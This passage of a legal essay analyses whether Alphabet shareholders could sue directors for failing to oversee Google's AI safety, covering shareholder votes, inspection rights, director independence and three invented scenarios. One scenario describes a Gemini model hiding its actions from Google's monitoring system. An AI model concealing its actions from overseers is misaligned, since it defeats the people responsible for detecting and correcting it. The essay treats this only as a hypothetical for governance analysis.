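The proposal received only 3.7% of the votes cast in June 2026. Larry Page and Sergey Brin could have defeated it alone, but most other shareholders did not support it either. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that it would have received 11.5% without the ten-vote Class B shares, assuming that all of them voted with the board. By the same method, the proposal for equal voting rights would have received about 96%, which suggests that outside shareholders were willing to oppose the founders on that issue.

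Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) suggests two reasons for opposing such a proposal. Investors dislike overriding a board unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution, and many worry that audit committees already have too much to do. The second reason fits Alphabet well because its Audit Committee is busy. The board had also just created a separate risk committee, so investors could vote against the proposal and still want the board to oversee AI.

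Support seems to have fallen. In June 2024, a proposal on AI principles and board oversight received about 935 million votes, with 11.7 billion against, according to Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024). That was 7.4% of the votes cast, twice the 2026 figure, though the two proposals were worded differently. A 2026 proposal about the data used to train AI received more support, at 12.2%.

### Late safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

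Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 without a model card. About three weeks later it published a six-page card, which critics found too sparse to show whether the model was safe. Google responded that the first release had been experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand.

In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking international commitments on AI safety it had signed in Seoul the year before. The commitments were voluntary, so publishing a report late did not obviously break any law. Under California's SB 53, Google could now be liable for a penalty if it released a new frontier model to the public and published the required report three weeks later.

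The test results themselves may be the more serious warning. The fuller results Google later published showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, although Google judged that it had not reached the critical level. Under the company's own system, passing the alert threshold meant that managers should prepare for a possible danger.

No public record shows that Alphabet's outside directors learned of the late documents or the cyber result. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and sits on the board, very probably knew about them when the model came out. Brin, who returned to work on Gemini in 2023, may also have known. The outside directors could have heard through the Audit and Compliance Committee, so a shareholder would look first at its minutes from spring 2025.

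### Deaths linked to chatbots

In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had killed himself sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. Google had employed Character.AI's founders before they started the company, and in August 2024 it rehired them and licensed the company's technology. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case. SHARE reports that Google and Character.AI have since settled that suit and others alleging that the chatbots harmed minors.

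In March 2026, the father of Jonathan Gavalas sued Google over its own chatbot, Gemini, alleging that it had deepened his son's delusions and encouraged his suicide. Gavalas, who lived in Florida, had killed himself in October 2025. Google said that Gemini had identified itself as an AI and had repeatedly referred Gavalas to a crisis line.

These are the most serious allegations in the public record, but the new state laws are poorly suited to them. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires mass casualties or enormous damage, so one person's suicide after months of conversation would probably not count. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a single death, but both deaths happened in the United States. The suits relied mainly on older law, such as product liability and negligence.

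The directors probably knew about the Character.AI litigation. Alphabet assigns "significant litigation" to the full board, which also oversees acquisitions, and Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in the Character.AI deal. The board's answer to the AI oversight proposal lists "online child welfare" among the risks that AI may affect. But the directors' knowledge is an inference from the board's duties, and no public document shows when they learned of the boy's death, what managers told them about Google's responsibility, or whether they asked if Gemini could cause similar harm.

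If the board learned of the Character.AI cases in 2024 or 2025, directors might have had a warning about chatbots in general before the death at issue in the Gavalas suit. But Google could reply that Character.AI designed its own product, which invited emotional attachment to fictional characters, while Gemini is a general assistant with different safeguards.

### The warnings that did reach directors

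The clearest evidence that Alphabet's board had notice of a problem concerns false statements by Google's AI. One of the 2026 shareholder proposals cited lawsuits in Delaware, Washington DC, Minnesota and Brazil over falsehoods that Google's models had allegedly produced. It also described how Google withdrew its Gemma model from one of its platforms in October 2025, after a US senator accused the model of inventing criminal allegations about her. Alphabet printed the proposal with the board's reasons for opposing it, so the directors can hardly deny knowing about those complaints.

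In a passage of its annual report that SHARE quotes, Alphabet warned investors more broadly that unintended consequences of its AI tools might "negatively affect human rights, privacy, employment, or other social concerns". The Risk and Compliance Committee's charter requires its members to review such disclosures, so Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington should all have seen this one. It shows that they knew AI could cause harm, which is common knowledge, but not that they knew of a particular danger or violation at Google.

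## An oversight claim over AI safety, step by step

No shareholder appears to have sued Alphabet's directors yet for failing to oversee the safety of Google's AI. The public record contains warnings about the technology but little sign that they reached the outside directors, so a pension fund that wanted to sue would have to find evidence early on that they did.

### Choosing a court

Many companies require shareholders to bring derivative suits in one named court. Neither Alphabet's *Bylaws* (2022) nor its *Certificate of Incorporation* (2022) contains such a requirement, so the fund could sue in Delaware or California. Delaware law would govern the directors' duties in either state. Delaware's judges know oversight claims best, but Chancellor McCormick has read warnings broadly and Justice Zurn has read them narrowly.

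Derivative suits have faced difficulty in California. In April 2022 a federal judge there dismissed, for the second time, a derivative suit accusing Alphabet's board of knowingly collecting children's data on YouTube, Law360 reported. Regulators had already penalised Google over its treatment of children's data.

Alphabet could also take away the choice of forum. A majority of its directors can amend the bylaws without a shareholder vote, and in *Boilermakers Local 154 Ret. Fund v. Chevron Corp.* (Justia), the Court of Chancery upheld forum clauses adopted by the boards of Chevron and FedEx.

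A new clause can end a suit already under way. In April 2024 Tesla announced that it would ask shareholders to approve a move to Texas and a bylaw requiring derivative suits to be filed there. Its existing bylaws still required such suits to be in Delaware, as Vice Chancellor David noted. Shareholders filed three suits in Delaware before the change took effect, and she dismissed all three in April 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Chancery Rejects “Race to the Courthouse”* (2026). Those shareholders knew the change was coming, though, and a judge might be less tolerant of a clause that a board adopted only after being sued.

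While Alphabet remains a Delaware company, it cannot shut shareholders out of Delaware's courts. A move to Texas would be more serious for shareholders who want to sue, because Texas lets public companies require a stake of up to 3% to bring a derivative suit. A 3% stake in Alphabet would be worth more than $100 billion. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have enough votes to approve a move.

### Getting the documents

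The fund would normally begin with an inspection demand, but Delaware's legislature made these demands less useful in March 2025 with amendments known as SB 21. Section 220 now limits "books and records" to a list of formal documents, such as minutes, board and committee materials, and director independence questionnaires. Informal email, which shareholders had often requested, is "noticeably absent" from the list, according to *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025).

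A shareholder who wants more has two options, which Mondaq describes as limited. If the company lacks certain formal records, such as minutes, a court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent". Otherwise the shareholder must show a "compelling need" and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the specific records are necessary. The first option is unlikely to help at Alphabet because its bylaws require every committee to keep regular minutes.

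Judges have read parts of the new law generously so far, but in cases quite unlike this one. In the first decision, the company failed to participate in good faith, so the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted the shareholder's allegations and awarded him nearly all the records he wanted. Alphabet would participate and contest every category of records. In the same decision, the court held that a demand is precise enough if the company can understand why the shareholder wants the records and what to look for, according to A&O Shearman's *Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220*. It also held that the requirement that records be "specifically related" to the shareholder's purpose did not change the law, as Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets Senate Bill 21's Amended Books and Records* explains. In a December 2025 ruling, the court applied the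 new limits to a shareholder who wanted to value a company, not investigate it, according to the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026).

Shareholders who want to inspect a company's records to investigate wrongdoing must first show a credible basis for suspecting it. In March 2026, a divided Delaware Supreme Court ruled in a case against Paramount that sufficiently reliable hearsay can provide that basis, according to A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026). The ruling helps shareholders and could matter for AI safety, where the first evidence of a problem may be a news story quoting unnamed employees. The Paramount case began before SB 21, but the credible-basis requirement is still in force.

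Some of the emails that Alphabet handed over before the 2019 complaint would probably be available today. The compensation committee's members approved Amit Singhal's exit package in one-line emails, and those emails seem to have been the decision itself. Alphabet's current bylaws let directors act without a meeting if they all consent in writing or electronically, and the company must then file the consents with its minutes. The amended statute covers records of committee actions, according to the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog.

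The emails about Andy Rubin's stock grant would be much harder to get. According to Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Order After Hearing* (2020), the shareholders relied on minutes and "related emails" to allege that Page had approved the grant himself and obtained the committee's approval later. The minutes alone might have shown an ordinary approval. Even under the old statute, the Court of Chancery treated informal materials such as emails as "the exception and not the rule" in a December 2025 decision, Morris James (2026) reports.

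Before suing over AI safety, the fund would probably not see the most revealing messages, which would be those between Google DeepMind's researchers, Google's managers and Sundar Pichai. It could see the minutes of the full board and the Risk and Compliance Committee, but it might not get every briefing paper. The statute covers materials that directors received in connection with actions they took, and Alphabet could argue that this excludes a safety briefing that was not followed by a vote.

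A stockholder might also rely on Alphabet's bylaws, which let any stockholder of record inspect the company's "other books and records" for a proper purpose, in language that resembles the old statute. SB 21 preserves some independent inspection rights, but a court would have to decide whether this bylaw creates one. Most investors hold shares through brokers and would first need to register them in their own names. The board could also amend the bylaw.

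### Finding five directors

Alphabet has ten directors, so the fund must disqualify five. It would need specific facts about each of Page, Brin and Pichai to count them among the five, because voting control alone does not disqualify a director.

| Directors | How a safety claim might disqualify them | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sundar Pichai | Runs Google, so he would probably know about a serious safety problem | Strong |
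| Sergey Brin | Has worked on Gemini since 2023 and may know about its test results | Depends on the documents |
| Larry Page | Close to Brin, but with no known role in safety decisions | Weak unless the full board was warned |
| Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez, Robin Washington | Make up both the Risk and Compliance Committee and the Audit Committee | Strong if either committee was warned |
| John Doerr, Ram Shriram | Early investors in Google with long ties to its founders | Weak unless the full board was warned |
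| John Hennessy, Frances Arnold | No obvious personal tie that would disqualify them | Weak unless the full board was warned |

The fund's easiest way to reach five directors is therefore to count Pichai, Brin and the three committee members. A written warning to the committee would implicate all three of its members, and a warning to the full board could implicate all ten directors. Without either warning, the fund has almost no chance, however dangerous the product was.

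Alphabet's stable board helps the fund. Courts look at the directors in office when the shareholder sues, and the ten elected in 2026 were the same ten as in 2025, according to SEC API, so any director who received a warning in 2025 is still on the board. But the board can enlarge itself by resolution and fill the new seats. If it added two directors before the suit, the fund would need six, and the new directors could serve on a special litigation committee without investigating their own conduct.

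### A system for AI risk

Under the first branch of the oversight test, the fund would have to show that the directors never tried to create a board-level system for monitoring AI safety. That would be very difficult, because the 2025 antitrust settlement with earlier shareholders gave Alphabet a Risk and Compliance Committee whose remit is broad enough to include AI safety. Alphabet's lawyers could submit the settlement as evidence.

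The committee would not settle the question entirely. Boeing's audit committee was responsible for risk in general but never discussed the 737 MAX's safety before the crashes, and the oversight claim against Boeing's directors went ahead. Alphabet could have a similar gap if its full board and the committee each assumed that the other was handling AI safety. If the minutes showed that neither had discussed it for two years, the fund would have a case like Marchand's against Blue Bell.

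Alphabet could dispute whether AI safety is mission-critical, since most of its revenue comes from advertising. That argument seems weak for a company that puts AI into nearly everything it sells. The board's statement that it discusses AI strategy "regularly and extensively" is a more realistic obstacle. A few pages on safety in the materials for those discussions would probably be enough to defeat the claim, because this branch requires only an attempt at oversight.

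### Warnings in the minutes

Alphabet's committees are more useful to the fund under the second branch, which covers directors who ignore red flags, because every scheduled report could give directors a written warning. California's safety law also requires developers to share employees' reports with directors, and these could be another source of warnings if they reach Alphabet's own board.

The fund would still have to overcome the second Boeing ruling. As Yim and colleagues read that ruling, a board's response to risks is a business judgment once a reporting system exists and the board is monitoring it. They think the ruling is narrower on liability than some other recent decisions. A quarterly chart showing that Gemini was getting better at cyberattacks would probably count as routine reporting, but a memo stating that Google had broken a safety law and asking the board to act would be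 much harder to dismiss that way.

None of the warnings on the public record comes close to that memo. The late safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not obviously break any law, and nothing public shows that managers mishandled the model's cyber result. The lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots are more serious, but how the directors responded is unknown. On the current evidence, a judge would very probably dismiss the suit.

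### Damage to Alphabet

A derivative suit also requires a loss to the company. Danger to the public counts only when it costs Alphabet money, for example through a fine, settlement, recall or cancelled contract. If an accident killed 40 people and Alphabet paid each of their families $2 million, the $80 million total would equal less than two hours of its 2025 revenue.

An AI catastrophe could do far more damage than Alphabet could pay for. Alphabet itself could lose no more than its own value, and its directors and their insurers could repay only a small fraction of that loss. A derivative suit would therefore cover the smallest share of the harm in the cases that people worried about AI fear most.

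Under its bylaws, Alphabet covers directors' legal expenses in a derivative suit if they acted in good faith. It does not promise to cover damages or settlement payments, which it would otherwise be paying to itself. The directors or, more likely, their insurers would have to pay those.

The three cases below are invented.

### A withheld incident report

In February 2027, engineers discover that a new Gemini model has been hiding some of its actions from Google's monitoring system during ordinary use. California's SB 53 treats this kind of deception as a critical safety incident if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and Google's lawyers conclude that it does. They tell Pichai, Brin and the three members of the Risk and Compliance Committee that Google has 15 days to report it. The five directors decide to wait ten weeks, until after a product launch, and the committee's minutes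 record why. An employee then reports the incident to the state. Google pays a $1 million fine, and Alphabet loses another $80 million in legal costs and cancelled contracts.

The fund would probably defeat a motion to dismiss. The directors knew what the law required and chose to break it, so the claim looks more like deliberate lawbreaking than poor oversight, and the fund need not argue about how obvious a red flag was. The fund can also point to exactly five directors who knew, including Brin. If nobody had told him, there would be only four, and the court might dismiss the case.

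Getting the minutes might be the hardest part, because Alphabet would try to black out the lawyers' advice as privileged. If the fund succeeded, I would expect a settlement with new reporting rules and little money. The fund would have to trace most of the $80 million to the delay, and some customers might have left over the incident anyway.

The result changes if managers hid the incident from the board, because the directors cannot have ignored something they never heard about. The fund could accuse the managers instead, and Alphabet's certificate protects directors, but not officers, from damages for carelessness. But the board would have nothing to fear from that case, so the decision to sue would normally belong to the board, as it did at McDonald's.

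### A cyberattack after a written warning

In April 2027 the papers for a full board meeting include a memo from Google's safety staff. The staff report that Google has released a model that reached the critical level for cyberattacks, without the safety case its own framework requires. They recommend restricting access until the safety case is finished. The directors note the memo and move on, then do the same in July and October. In December criminals use the model to shut down the computers of forty hospitals. Patients die, and Alphabet pays $3 billion to settle the resulting lawsuits.

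This is the strongest of the three cases, and the fund would probably get past dismissal. SB 53 penalises a large developer for not following its published framework, so here the directors knew that Google itself was breaking the law. That distinguishes the case from SolarWinds, which the directors could cite because outsiders committed the crime there too. All ten directors received the memo, which described the danger that later materialised and included a request for a specific response.

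At trial, the fund would have to show that finishing the safety case would have prevented the attack, which Alphabet would dispute. Most such cases settle before trial. Boeing recovered about 1% of its estimated loss, and Meta about 2.4% of the sum its shareholders sought. The same percentages of $3 billion would give Alphabet roughly $30 million to $70 million. It might recover more, because insurance probably limited the payments in those larger cases.

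If the directors had instead responded to the April memo by ordering managers to finish the safety case within 60 days and asking for monthly updates, a judge would probably dismiss the suit, as Zurn did with the second Boeing case, even if the work ran late and the hospitals suffered the same attack. The fund's best hope would be evidence that the directors let the delay continue because restricting the model would reduce revenue, which is close to what McCormick found suspicious at Regions Bank.

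If Google had instead followed its framework completely, and the memo had warned only that the model was dangerous, the fund's claim would be based only on a business risk. The fund could quote the Delaware opinion that accepts warnings of a "corporate trauma" as well as warnings of illegality, but it would probably lose.

### A risky release without an accident

In this case Google obeys every law and follows its framework. Its safety staff tell the board that a new model has a 1 in 50 chance of contributing to a disaster that kills a million people. The directors question them for three hours, then approve the release because rival models are almost as capable. Nothing goes wrong, and the model earns billions of dollars.

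A judge would dismiss the suit, even though most people would find the expected toll of 20,000 deaths (the probability multiplied by the number of deaths) appalling. The directors informed themselves, broke no law and thought they were serving the company, and Alphabet suffered no loss for them to repay.

The fund could sue before the release instead of waiting for an accident, but it would then be asking a judge to decide how much risk is acceptable, which the business judgment rule exists to prevent. The fund would have a better basis for a suit if Google had told the public that the risk was negligible, because SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. That case would be about the statement, and Google could avoid it by being honest about the 1 in 50 risk.

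### What lawyers and scholars expect

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, by Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis of WilmerHale, reported in May 2026 that no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk. The T-Mobile case concerned AI training, but the issue was whether directors had favoured a controlling shareholder. *Operational AI Washing*, published in Law360 later that year by lawyers at Akerman, said much the same about the lack of rulings and added that earlier oversight cases provide a "blueprint". No such ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026.

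The WilmerHale lawyers consider how courts are likely to apply the established oversight principles to AI. They also note that AI systems are often black boxes, which, in the words of Bongiorno and colleagues, "complicates internal monitoring and post-incident diagnosis". This could hurt either side, because a board that cannot explain an accident will struggle to reassure a court, and a shareholder will struggle to show that a particular warning pointed to that accident.

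Pierluigi Matera's 2026 paper, which he summarises on CLS Blue Sky Blog, mostly concerns companies that use AI to watch for compliance problems. He argues that directors cannot have consciously disregarded a warning that the AI system never produced. But they could still have consciously disregarded signs that the system was failing, such as a fall in the number of alerts or a mismatch between its output and what regulators and whistleblowers report. He also thinks directors may rely on experts and vendors only if they keep checking whether that reliance is reasonable.

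Matera's argument applies well to an AI developer. Suppose Google used one model to flag dangerous behaviour in another, and after an update the flags dropped by half while employees' complaints doubled. Directors who saw both figures and asked nothing would be in a worse position than directors who saw only the drop in flags. Matera does not think this lowers the standard for liability, since a shareholder must still prove bad faith.

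The law firm Akin is more worried for directors in *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026). It argues that AI regulation is too fragmented to give boards a baseline that would let them feel safe, and that oversight scattered among operating teams is not enough. Regulation may be that fragmented for an ordinary company using AI tools, but new safety laws are starting to give the largest developers a baseline. Breaking those laws would be the kind of clear violation shareholders need for an oversight claim.

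One argument for using fiduciary law to address catastrophic AI risk at all is that a handful of directors can stop a release, and state fines are too small to hold their attention. Roy Shapira's work on oversight claims in general suggests a second argument, that litigation brings out information regulators and the public would not otherwise get. SB 21 weakens this second argument because it prevents shareholders from getting many of the most revealing documents until a suit survives dismissal.

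The main argument against such a claim is that directors owe these duties to the company. If a gamble with other people's lives is good for Alphabet on average, fiduciary law gives directors no reason to refuse it. Yehonatan Shiman's complaint that oversight claims have become "oversized" would also apply, since judges would face technical disputes that divide specialists. And if written warnings become evidence against directors, managers may stop writing them, or send them through lawyers to keep them privileged.

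I find the case for a narrow role more convincing. Judges can decide whether directors knowingly let Google break a safety law without deciding how safe an AI model should be. On this view, legislators set the standard and shareholders help enforce it, so weak laws would limit what the claim can achieve.

### Terms a settlement could contain

The 2025 antitrust settlement is the obvious model for an AI settlement. Judge Lin said its three main elements were a spending minimum, a board committee and a series of corporate reforms (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Prelim Settlement Approval Hearing Transcript*, 2025). An AI settlement could build on that committee by adding terms that Alphabet or another company has already accepted in some form.

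| Possible term | Closest precedent | What it would change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put AI safety in the Risk and Compliance Committee's charter | Compliance duties at Alphabet, 2020 | Removes doubt about which directors are responsible |
| Tell the committee whenever a model passes an alert threshold or reaches a critical level | Advance rules for reporting incidents at Alphabet, 2020 | Google's framework contains no commitment to tell Alphabet's directors |
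| Let Google DeepMind's safety leaders report directly to the committee | Reporting line for compliance heads at Alphabet, 2020 | Warnings would not have to pass through Pichai |
| Appoint directors with expertise in AI safety | Technical experts at Boeing, 2021 | Someone on the board could challenge a safety case |
| Commission outside audits and give the results to the board | Audits at Pinterest, 2021 | Could start before Illinois requires them in 2028 |
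| Make the shareholders' lawyers publish progress reports before receiving their full fee | Court order at Pinterest, 2022 | Gives an outsider a reason to check |

The second term would probably be the most useful. It would cost almost nothing and would create a record of which directors knew about a dangerous capability and when. Alphabet might resist it for that reason, as it resisted the committee itself. A spending pledge would be easier to obtain but less useful, unless the agreement stated how much Google already spent on safety and required the new money to be in addition to that amount.

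The shareholders could also ask for a rule barring Google from releasing a model at a critical level until the committee approves the safety case. That would give outside directors a veto, which goes well beyond anything in Alphabet's earlier settlements. The company could fairly object that three part-time directors are poorly placed to judge the science. A compromise is more likely, in which the committee receives the safety case before release and records any objections.

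How long a settlement term lasted would depend partly on how Alphabet adopted it. Once a settlement expires, the board alone can rewrite a committee charter. The certificate of incorporation requires audit, nominating and compensation committees, and removing any of those requirements takes a unanimous board and two-thirds of the voting power, more than the 52.7% that Page and Brin hold. An AI safety committee with the same protection would be very hard to abolish, but creating that protection would require the founders' votes.

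A judge can approve or reject a settlement but could not add any of this to it. If the case went to trial, the usual remedy would be damages. Scott+Scott, the firm behind the antitrust settlement, doubted that a court could order a company to reorganise its compliance work even after a shareholder won. An order to stop training a model, or to keep it off the market for a year, would go much further.

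A settlement also could not reduce the founders' control without their agreement. Changing the ten votes attached to each Class B share requires the consent of every director and a majority of the voting power. Page and Brin could each block the change as directors, or together as shareholders.
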